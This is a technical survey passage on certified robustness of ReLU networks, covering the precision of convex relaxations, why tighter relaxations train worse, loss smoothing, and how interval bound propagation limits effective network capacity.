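ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise linear functions. For each class of such functions, Baader and colleagues asked whether every function in the class can be computed by a finite ReLU network whose analysis is precise, meaning that the computed range equals the true range on every input box.

| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All piecewise linear |
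|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

The DeepPoly row covers versions that always use λ = 0 or always use λ = 1. The two versions are equally expressive, because the identity ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x) converts a network suited to one into a network suited to the other.

The function |x| is convex but not monotone, and interval analysis is not precise for any network that computes it. DeepPoly with λ = 0 is precise for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. On any interval containing zero, the lower bounds of both ReLUs are zero, so their sum is the true minimum of |x|. The two upper bounds are lines, and their sum is a line that meets |x| at both ends of the interval.

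For functions that are neither convex nor concave, the multi-neuron result needs only one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a linear function of its neurons and its input. A linear function has the same maximum and minimum over a set of points as over their convex hull, so relaxing the whole layer jointly never changes the output's range. For example, the ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. On [−1, 2], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 4/3, while the joint relaxation gives the exact maximum of 1.

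Baader and colleagues also found that the triangle permits an "exponentially larger" solution space than DeepPoly for convex functions. A one-layer network can build each kink of a convex function from a neuron that faces left or one that faces right, if it adjusts its linear term to match. For example,

|x| = −x + 2·ReLU(x).

On [−1, 1], DeepPoly with λ = 0 gives this network a lower bound of −1, although it was exact for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The triangle relaxation is exact for both networks.

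In general, DeepPoly with λ = 0 is precise only when the neurons face away from the function's minimum, while the triangle is precise for every arrangement of directions. A convex function with a flat bottom and 20 kinks therefore has one suitable arrangement under DeepPoly and 2^20, or about a million, under the triangle. Baader and colleagues conjecture that training with a tighter relaxation would make more functions available to a network of the same size. The count covers one-layer networks for functions of a single variable, so it is only weak evidence about image classifiers.

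### The maximum of two numbers

With two or more inputs, even the triangle fails on very simple functions. The larger of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the true maximum of y + ReLU(x − y) is 1. Interval bounds limit y and the ReLU to at most 1 each, so they bound the sum by 2. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the sum is at most (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. At that point the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5.

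A relaxation that also uses y can add the bound ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x never exceeds 1. This gives the sum its exact upper bound of 1. Baader and colleagues classify a bound as multi-neuron if it involves several inputs jointly, even when it limits the output of only one neuron.

The triangle relaxation's failure on max(x, y) is surprising because the function is convex and monotone. Evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range on that box.

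Rewriting the network can repair the bound on one chosen box. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y))

equals max(x, y) on the unit square, and even intervals give its exact range there, [0, 1]. On the smaller square where x and y lie in [0, 0.5], however, the triangle's upper bound for this network is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has precise triangle bounds on every box. Any such network is linear on each of finitely many regions of the plane, so somewhere on the diagonal x = y there is a small square in which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that square, merging all the switching neurons into a single ReLU(x − y) plus a linear term gives a network whose triangle bounds are at least as tight as the original's. The only network of that form that computes the maximum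 is y + ReLU(x − y). On a square of side s, its upper bound is too high by s/2, so the original network's bound is too high by at least as much.

Because the error shrinks with the square, a network can be built to confine its errors to very small boxes. The universal approximation theorem for intervals also holds for every tighter relaxation, so for any chosen tolerance, some network has triangle bounds within that tolerance on every box, which is enough for robustness proofs. The negative result therefore doesn't set an upper limit on certified accuracy, and Baader and colleagues do not estimate how much accuracy a network of fixed size might lose because of it.

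### The universal convex barrier

Multi-neuron relaxations overcome the limit for max(x, y), but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even a relaxation that takes the exact convex hull of each entire layer can have an arbitrarily large error. The paper calls this the universal convex barrier.

The trouble starts with a second hidden layer. A simple case of their construction has one input x in [−1, 1] and computes

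p = ReLU(x + 1), q = ReLU(x), f = 2|p − 1| + 2|q − 0.5|,

with two further ReLUs for each absolute value. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (p, q) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another straight line to (2, 1). The smallest value of f along this bent path is 1. But the convex hull of the path includes (1, 0.5), the midpoint between its ends, and f is 0 there. The relaxation of the next layer starts from the whole hull, so the computed lower bound is 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000.

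Relaxing both hidden layers together would solve this case, so Mao and colleagues inserted extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. With enough of these layers, a relaxation that spans any fixed fraction of the network's depth, even 99 percent, cannot relate the layers before them to the layers after them. Only a relaxation that spans the full depth is always exact, and it would have to compute the convex hull of the entire network's graph. The same limit applies to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Like the hardness results for verification, this result establishes that such networks exist but does not show that trained classifiers are among them.

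One way past the barrier is to add neurons without changing the function. The abstract speaks of a polynomial number of them, and the proof in the current version needs only two per output. If m and n are the exact minimum and maximum of f on the input set, the new network is

g = m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − n).

In the example, m = 1 and n = 3. The joint relaxation of the two new neurons keeps their difference between 0 and 2, so the computed range is exactly [1, 3], however loose the earlier bounds were. As a verification method this is circular, because the transformation uses m and n, the values verification is supposed to find. Mao and colleagues accept that the transformation is impractical and value the theorem as a result about expressiveness. It implies that any continuous piecewise linear function on any fixed input set can be represented by a network that a multi-neuron relaxation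 bounds exactly.

They present this as something no single-neuron relaxation can do, but the comparison is uneven. The theorem of Baader and colleagues requires one network to be precise on every box, whereas this one allows a new network for each input set. Under the easier condition, plain intervals succeed too. Nesting the two new neurons gives

3 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(f − 1)),

and interval arithmetic returns exactly [1, 3] for it. The advantage of multi-neuron relaxations is clearer for max(x, y), where the one-layer network y + ReLU(x − y) is exact on every box.

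The other way past the barrier is to partition the input, as branch and bound does. A layer-by-layer hull is exact on any piece of the input whose image stays convex through every layer. In the example, splitting the input at x = 0 is enough, because each half of the bent path is a line segment.

Mao and colleagues show that multi-neuron relaxations never need more pieces than single-neuron ones, and sometimes need far fewer. For the maximum of d numbers, branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) pieces (1,024 when d = 11), while the multi-neuron relaxation needs one. This comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until no neuron is unstable. A real verifier stops splitting a piece as soon as its bound proves a positive margin, so the saving in practice could be much smaller. Finding the exact hull of a wide layer also takes a great deal of computation.

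### The paradox of certified training

Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which certified training has so far used only for verification. Training with tighter single-neuron relaxations has had discouraging results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each with the relaxation used to train it.

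DeepZ uses the triangle's upper line with a parallel lower line. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact relations everywhere else. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bounds, without the extra interval loss of the CROWN-IBP method in CTBENCH. The tightness score summarises how much each relaxation certifies on one normally trained MNIST network across a range of radii, with higher scores meaning tighter bounds. The last two columns give certified accuracy in percent for small convolutional networks.

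| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Intervals gave the loosest bounds and the best networks. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training loss, continuity and sensitivity.

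A discontinuous loss can jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1] and a single weight w. The ReLU's input lies in [w − 1, w + 1]. If w is at or just below 0, DeepPoly chooses λ = 0 and gives a lower bound of 1, which is exact. If w is just above 0, it chooses λ = 1 and the lower bound becomes w, which is close to 0. Suppose we train to minimize this bound, starting at w = 0.5. Gradient descent lowers w steadily until it steps across 0, where the bound jumps to 1 and the gradient is zero, so w stays there. The gradient before that step does not reflect the jump. Interval analysis gives the exact bound on both sides of 0, so DeepPoly is not always tighter, though it usually is.

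Sensitivity measures how complicated the output bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient and derived the resulting bound. For intervals, it is piecewise linear in δ. For DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) introduces a division at every unstable neuron, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. In a network with three weight layers of 100 neurons each, those polynomials can reach degree 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

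The pattern in the table fits this explanation, though the table covers only five relaxations, and they differ in several ways at once. Sungyoon Lee and colleagues (2021) also blamed the shape of the loss in an earlier theoretical analysis. Jovanović and colleagues point out that this analysis assumed Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the loss can change, and that the discontinuous relaxations violate this assumption.

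In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval bounds before every ReLU. One version widened the bounds by a fixed amount. The others never widened them by more than that amount, but the widening jumped as the bounds changed, so these versions were strictly tighter but discontinuous. When the fixed amount was 1, the continuous version averaged 80.0 percent certified accuracy on MNIST over four runs. The version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8 percent, so its extra tightness helped more than its discontinuity hurt. The version with the most jumps reached only 57.0 percent, so enough discontinuity can make training much worse even when the bounds are tighter.

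Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations in many ways, but no modified version outperformed intervals. Improving one property often damaged another. For example, fixing CROWN's choice of lower bound removed one kind of jump but introduced another, and a further change to remove that jump made the relaxation much looser.

### Smoothing the loss

Instead of changing the relaxation, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the loss that the optimiser works on. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

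L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable even if L has jumps, provided L doesn't grow too fast. In the one-weight example, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a slope roughly as wide as σ. A very small σ leaves the bad local minima in place, and a very large one flattens the loss until the good minima disappear too.

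Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. One, Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE), evaluates the loss at pairs of points, θ + e and θ − e, and moves θ towards those with lower loss. It needs no gradients and can detect jumps in the loss, but it used 256 evaluations per step, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. Balauca and colleagues tested it on CNN3, a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and verified the results with MN-BaB. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

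| Task | Intervals, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

Intervals beat DeepPoly on all four tasks with ordinary gradients but lost to it on all four with PGPE. This reversal supports the idea that the shape of the loss was limiting DeepPoly's results, but part of it comes from intervals doing worse with PGPE. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, whose interval bounds are usually very loose, which may have disadvantaged intervals. At the two larger radii, intervals with ordinary gradients were still the best of the four combinations of relaxation and optimizer.

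PGPE also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. Balauca and colleagues used it on a network of about 1,100 weights with α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of the lower bounds. Certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 rose from 85.00 percent with DeepPoly to 85.15 percent, or 15 images.

The faster approximation, Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights. Two samples per step are enough, so training takes only about twice as long as with DeepPoly alone. However, the average leaves out the effect of jumps in the loss. In the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the true slope of the smoothed bound at w = 0 is about −3.5 because the unsmoothed bound drops there. RGS averages a gradient of 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and gets +0.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS isn't guaranteed to recover the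 smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous, so their theorem doesn't explain the results of RGS.

Those results are still the strongest in the paper. CNN5 is a deeper network with up to about 1.2 million weights, depending on the dataset, and CNN5-L is a wider version. The figures are certified accuracy in percent, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

| Task and network | Intervals | DeepPoly | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly, RGS |
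|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN5 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 96.25 | 97.15 |
| MNIST, 0.1, CNN5-L | – | – | 97.17 | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN5 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 53.81 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN5-L | – | – | 56.36 | 59.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN5 | 13.92 | – | 18.07 | 19.73 |
| MNIST, 0.3, CNN5 | 87.71 | – | 88.68 | 87.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN5 | 29.12 | – | 29.62 | 25.25 |

At small radii, DeepPoly with RGS achieved higher certified accuracy than MTL-IBP in every comparison on the same network. On CNN5-L at 2/255, the difference was 2.98 points. Higher accuracy under attack (61.23 versus 59.05 percent) accounts for 2.18 of those points, and a smaller undecided share accounts for the other 0.80. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.64 percent versus 70.60 percent.

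Smoothing accounts for only part of the improvement. On CNN5 at 2/255, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients was already 7.80 points ahead of intervals, and RGS added another 1.75. The paradox therefore held on the tiny CNN3 and at large radii, but not on this deeper network at a small radius. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more with depth, because the errors of a loose relaxation can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

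At large radii, DeepPoly with RGS performed worse than plain interval training. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, and that a network then needs the strong regularisation of interval training to be verifiable at all.

### Expressivity or optimisation

A theorem of Jovanović and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies on the same network. The best network for the looser relaxation therefore scores at least as well under the tighter one, so with a perfect optimiser, the tighter relaxation could never do worse on the training images. The hBox relaxation is strictly tighter than intervals but scored 3.1 points lower on the convolutional MNIST network and 17.0 points lower on a fully connected one. A limit on what hBox can express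 cannot explain those losses, although the theorem doesn't cover new test images.

The theorem doesn't apply to DeepPoly, which is looser than intervals in some cases, but the large-radius experiments provide similar evidence. When Balauca and colleagues started DeepPoly training with RGS from an interval-trained CNN5 instead of from scratch, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 25.25 to 29.25 percent. The architecture, relaxation and radius were the same, so a better network existed that training from scratch failed to find. That accuracy was only 0.13 points above the initial interval-trained network's and still below MTL-IBP's.

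Optimisation therefore limits these small networks more than expressivity does. The expressivity theorems also matter less when a complete verifier checks the final network, because the relaxation used in training then affects the result only through the trained weights.

Evidence for larger networks is missing, because Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7. Computing DeepPoly's bounds for it took too much computation. Their best CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 reaches 59.34 percent certified accuracy. It beats CTBENCH's interval-trained CNN7, which reaches 55.99 percent and has more than ten times as many weights. A CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP is still about four or five points ahead, at 63.24 percent in the results they list and 64.41 percent in CTBENCH.

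## How training on bounds reduces effective capacity

Interval bounds in the training loss shape a network's weights, even if a complete verifier does the final check. One explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks is that these bounds reduce effective capacity, the range of functions a network can fit in practice under a given loss. The number of weights stays the same, but training steers the network away from many functions those weights could represent.

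### Weights that cancel

The mechanism already appears in a network of two linear layers with no ReLUs. Suppose the first layer computes x + y and x − y, and the second adds the results:

W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], W₂ = [1, 1], so W₂W₁ = [2, 0].

Suppose a network has hidden values x + y and x − y, and its output is their sum, 2x. If x and y can each move by ε, the output can move by 2ε. Interval arithmetic gives each hidden value a radius of 2ε and adds the two to get 4ε, because it doesn't account for the y terms canceling.

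For any two linear layers, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε and the interval radius is |W₂||W₁|ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the two are equal on every input box only if no paths cancel, meaning that for each input-output pair, the products of the weights along the connecting paths are all non-negative or all non-positive.

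An interval loss treats the example network as if its output could move by 4ε. Training can reduce this radius by shrinking the weights or by rearranging them so that nothing cancels. Rearranging them here doesn't have to change the function, because if both hidden neurons compute x, the output is still 2x and the interval radius falls to 2ε.

Rearranging is harder when several outputs share the same hidden neurons. If all the weights are nonzero and the interval bounds are exact, one can assign a plus or minus sign to each input and output so that raising an input raises the outputs with the same sign and lowers the others. With three outputs, at least two must have the same sign, so every input moves those two in the same direction. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² input-output pairs can have their signs chosen freely, which is 19 of 100 when d = 10.

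The rule is less strict for networks with zero weights. If each output has its own hidden neuron, there is only one path from any input to any output, so nothing can cancel. A linear network with enough hidden neurons can therefore compute any linear function with exact interval bounds. But its outputs then no longer share hidden neurons, and sharing is how a layer of limited width can serve many outputs. ReLUs also relax the rule, because paths through an inactive neuron are removed, and different images deactivate different neurons.

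### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues measure how close a network comes to this condition by its propagation tightness:

τ = (radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs) / (interval radius).

The example network has a tightness τ of 0.5. A value of 1 means interval bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means they are almost useless. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor, so τ measures cancellation rather than weight size.

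The true radius is too hard to compute for a large ReLU network, so a local version replaces it. This version keeps only the neurons that are active at a given image and treats them as a linear network. On a small MNIST network, it came within 0.5 percent of the exact value for radii up to 0.05 and within 2.2 percent at 0.1.

With random initial weights, positive and negative contributions largely cancel. If n hidden neurons connect an input to an output, the sum of n products with random signs grows roughly like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. The resulting tightness is about √(π/2n), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. The upper limit on tightness shrinks by this factor again with every two layers, so for six linear layers of 500 neurons it is 0.056³, or less than 0.0002. ReLUs raise the two-layer figure by a factor of only about 1.4. Interval training therefore starts far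 from exact bounds and has to remove a lot of cancellation.

A theorem for linear networks gives conditions under which a small gradient step that reduces the gap between the interval loss and the clean loss can't, to a first approximation, lower the tightness τ. The assumptions are strong, including that τ is the same for every input-output pair, so the experiments are better evidence for real networks.

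The table below gives their results, in percent accuracy, for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT combines adversarial search with the DeepZ relaxation and uses no interval bounds, while IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. The results for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
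|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, but the relationship between tightness and certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, so interval bounds on it are about 30 times too wide, but a stronger verifier can still certify it. At 8/255, the two networks with nearly exact interval bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

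Varying the training radius on a three-layer network produced the same pattern. With interval training, tightness rose with the radius to 0.98, while PGD training hardly affected it. High tightness lowered certified accuracy at radii up to about 1.3/255 and raised it at about 2.6/255 and above.

CTBENCH (Mao et al.) compared certified accuracy with tightness across six certified training methods. At the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by tightness. At the larger radius there was no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Tightness is therefore a good measure of how strongly a training method constrains the weights, but not of how many useful functions the constraint excludes.

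### Inactive neurons

Interval training also tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that stays at zero throughout the ball adds nothing to the interval radius of the next layer. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) describes how neurons tend to become inactive, especially when training raises the ball's radius quickly, and how too many inactive neurons reduce capacity and block gradients.

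Müller and colleagues counted active and unstable neurons in CNN7 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They used interval bounds to decide which neurons were unstable, so the last column gives upper limits.

| Training | Active on the unaltered image (percent) | Unstable within the ball (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2 | 1.18 |
| SABR | 35.9 | 3.67 |
| PGD | 36.5 | 65.5 |

The IBP network has noticeably fewer active neurons per image than the PGD network, while the SABR network has almost as many. This fits the capacity account, since SABR is also the more accurate of the two certified networks. But a neuron that is inactive on one image may respond to others, and the average number of active neurons doesn't show how often this happens. The average is the same if every neuron responds to a quarter of the images as it is if a quarter of the neurons respond to every image and the rest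 never respond, even though the first network could have far more capacity.

CTBENCH shows that a network with fewer active neurons can be more accurate. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP activated fewer neurons than IBP but had higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, where the task is harder, both kept more neurons active. EDAC, the stronger of the two adversarial methods, behaved similarly. Mao and colleagues suggest that performance depends on whether a method can keep neurons active when the task needs them. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, the adversarial methods did this, but none of the certified methods did.

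### Loss surfaces, shared mistakes and weight norms

Unstable neurons divide the perturbation ball into regions where the network is linear. When there are many boundaries between these regions, the loss surface is fragmented, and both attacks and proofs are harder. Mao and colleagues estimated fragmentation by sampling 50 altered versions of each image and counting the neurons that changed state. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as much fragmentation as the EDAC network. Adversarial training had already reduced fragmentation greatly compared with ordinary training.

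A smoother loss surface near the test images is weak evidence of lost capacity. A robust classifier should give nearly constant answers within each ball, so it needs few boundaries there. It does need boundaries between images of different classes, but this measurement doesn't cover those.

The certified networks succeed, as well as fail, on many of the same images. All six CTBENCH methods certified the same 4,311 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, compared with 507 expected if their failures were independent. At 8/255, the figures were 2,268 and 18. A restriction common to all six methods could produce this agreement, but so could a set of images that are hard for any classifier.

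Comparing networks of different sizes helps a little to separate these explanations. On MNIST at 0.3, an IBP-trained CNN5, a smaller five-layer network, left 771 images uncertified, and CNN7 left 620. Both networks left the same 526 images uncertified, while independent failures would have overlapped on 48. The larger network certified 245 images that the smaller one did not, but lost 94 that the smaller one had certified. Extra capacity helped, but about two thirds of the smaller network's failures remained.

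Weight norms are even less informative. Müller and colleagues summed the absolute weights entering each neuron, which gives the factor by which it enlarges a box of equal sides. In the first convolutional layer, the average was 4.56 for the PGD network and 0.64 for the IBP network. In the last linear layer, it was 40.07 for PGD and 97.20 for IBP, so IBP training did not simply shrink all the weights.

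Norms also don't measure cancellation. In the two-layer example, changing the single −1 to 1 leaves every norm unchanged but raises tightness from 0.5 to 1 and changes the function from 2x to 2x + 2y.

### How small boxes and mixed losses restore capacity

SABR's smaller boxes reduce the pressure on the weights more than proportionally to their size. Cutting a box's radius to a tenth also cuts the radius of a linear layer's output box to a tenth. A ReLU layer can reduce it further, because a small box leaves most inactive neurons inactive, while a large box makes some of them unstable, so they pass on part of the radius.

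For example, suppose the centres of the ReLUs' input intervals are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and every interval has radius r, with r at most 1. Neurons with centres below −r output zero. The others have output intervals from zero to a value between 0 and r, and the average output radius across all neurons is r²/4. Cutting r to a tenth therefore cuts the average output radius to a hundredth. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than linearly with r whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size, and inactive neurons outnumber active ones in their trained networks.

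The size of the box that training propagates also explains most of the variation in tightness. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained SABR networks with several combinations of ε and λ, and found that tightness depended mainly on the box radius, λε, rather than on ε alone. In CTBENCH, the best SABR setting for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 used a training radius of 3/255 and λ = 0.1, for a box radius of 0.3/255. At 8/255, the best λ was 0.7, for a box radius of 5.6/255, almost 19 times as large.

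MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives the interval loss less weight. When the bounds are far from certifying an image, raising the upper bound on the wrong class's lead by one unit adds about one unit to the interval loss but, with α = 0.01, only about 0.01 to the total loss. A cancellation that raises this bound by one unit is therefore worth keeping if it lowers the adversarial part of the loss by slightly more than 0.01. Pure IBP has no adversarial term, so training keeps a cancellation only if it improves the interval bound itself.

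Müller and colleagues found that SABR's training loss conflicts less with the clean loss than IBP's does. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the clean loss, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and got 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. When they compared the training loss with the loss on attacked images instead, the similarity was 0.80 for IBP and 0.91 for SABR. They measured each training loss on the network trained with it, so the comparison reflects differences between the networks as well as between the losses.

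The benefit may extend beyond classifiers. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reports a preliminary test with variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. On CIFAR-10 with an attack radius of 8/255, using a box with a tenth of that radius improved the baseline score by about 13 percent and the certified score by about 1 percent.

Restoring capacity makes networks harder to verify. At 2/255, interval bounds alone certify more than half of the test images for CTBENCH's IBP network, but only 12.12 percent for SABR and 0.72 percent for STAPS. A complete verifier recovers these losses but needs more time. Certification at 2/255 took about 36 hours for the IBP network and about 75 for the MTL-IBP network, compared with roughly 5 and 16 hours at 8/255.

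Part of the extra work comes from neurons that change state, and part from looser bounds. In the IBP network at 2/255, sampling found 0.97 percent of neurons unstable, and interval bounds capped the share at 1.26 percent. For MTL-IBP, the two figures were 1.53 and 3.42 percent. The gap between the sampled figure and the cap includes neurons that never change state.

Reducing regularisation isn't enough by itself. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, SABR, which centres a small box on the attack point, reached 80.4 percent clean and 61.0 percent certified accuracy. Centring the box on the original image raised clean accuracy to 82.5 percent but cut certified accuracy to 27.4 percent. Placing it at random inside the ball gave 84.1 percent clean and 28.3 percent certified accuracy. The constraint has to apply where the network is most likely to fail, and the attack finds those points.

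### Does a larger network help?

If interval training wastes capacity, adding capacity should help. How the network grows should matter too, because with random weights, interval bounds loosen much faster with depth than with width.

A bottleneck shows why width is useful. Suppose images of d pixels vary in only k independent directions. A linear layer with k neurons can then store every image without loss, and a second layer can restore it. But for randomly oriented directions and large d, Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic enlarges the radius of the input box about 0.64k times on average, while the smallest box containing all the possible outputs grows only about 0.8√k times for large k. With k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. A hidden layer with d neurons can avoid this growth by copying each pixel separately.

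Their experiments are broadly consistent with this. They trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell up to seven layers and rose afterwards, which they interpret as stronger regularisation. When they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, the certified share kept rising, but by less and less.

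The drop beyond seven layers occurs even though deeper networks can represent the same functions as seven-layer ones. ReLU outputs are never negative, so adding a layer that copies its input, followed by another ReLU, changes neither the function nor the interval bounds. A 13-layer network could therefore match a seven-layer one exactly, as long as the added layers keep the same size, but training failed to find such a solution. This suggests that the loss of effective capacity with depth is at least partly an optimisation problem, like the paradox of tighter relaxations.

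On test images, the gains from width are small. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for CNN7 and a wider version, which is four times as wide for MNIST and twice as wide for the other datasets.

| Task | Training | Usual width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26 | 93.35 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38 | 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 |
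| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 |

Mao, Müller and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but their figures show a slight fall for IBP at 8/255. Several of the gains are within random variation. CTBENCH's IBP networks at 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.68 points across three seeds, twice the gain from doubling the width. The capacity account predicts the direction of most of these changes, but doubling the width does little to close a gap of eight or sixteen points. Wider networks can also be harder to verify. In the 2026 verification benchmark, there were more timeouts on the wider CNN7.

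Width makes a much larger difference in small networks. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 from 67.71 to 79.89 percent. Tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803, so the larger network could tolerate more cancellation. Müller and colleagues found that the choice of box size mattered more when they halved the number of filters in a CNN7.

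Another way to test whether a network lacks capacity is to add a further penalty on its weights, which should lower its accuracy if it does. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues added a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights to IBP training. At 8/255, this lowered certified accuracy from 35.28 to 34.36 percent. At 2/255, the same penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45 to 55.99 percent, and only stronger penalties did harm. A penalty also helped on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Lack of capacity therefore seems to be a more serious problem at the large radius than at the small ones.

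### Functions that robustness might forbid anyway

Losing some of these functions may do little harm. Any method that makes a network robust must stop it from relying on details that an attacker can change, so part of the restriction would be necessary even with perfect bounds.

But cancellation can make a network robust. In the two-layer example, the two paths from y cancel, so the output doesn't respond to y at all. Interval arithmetic still treats the network as if it were as sensitive to y as to x, so the interval loss penalises this robustness along with real weaknesses.

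*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* describes the same problem in terms of decision boundaries. The loss penalises even the best possible robust classifier for a task if the enlarged set of outputs used in training crosses the classifier's decision boundary, even though no permitted perturbation crosses it. This can happen more often with looser relaxations.

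In CTBENCH at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 8.31 points above the IBP network's accuracy under attack. So CNN7 can represent functions that are robust on more of the test images than the one IBP training found, and requiring robustness doesn't rule them out. Pure interval training would have penalised the MTL-IBP network heavily because its interval bounds are very loose.

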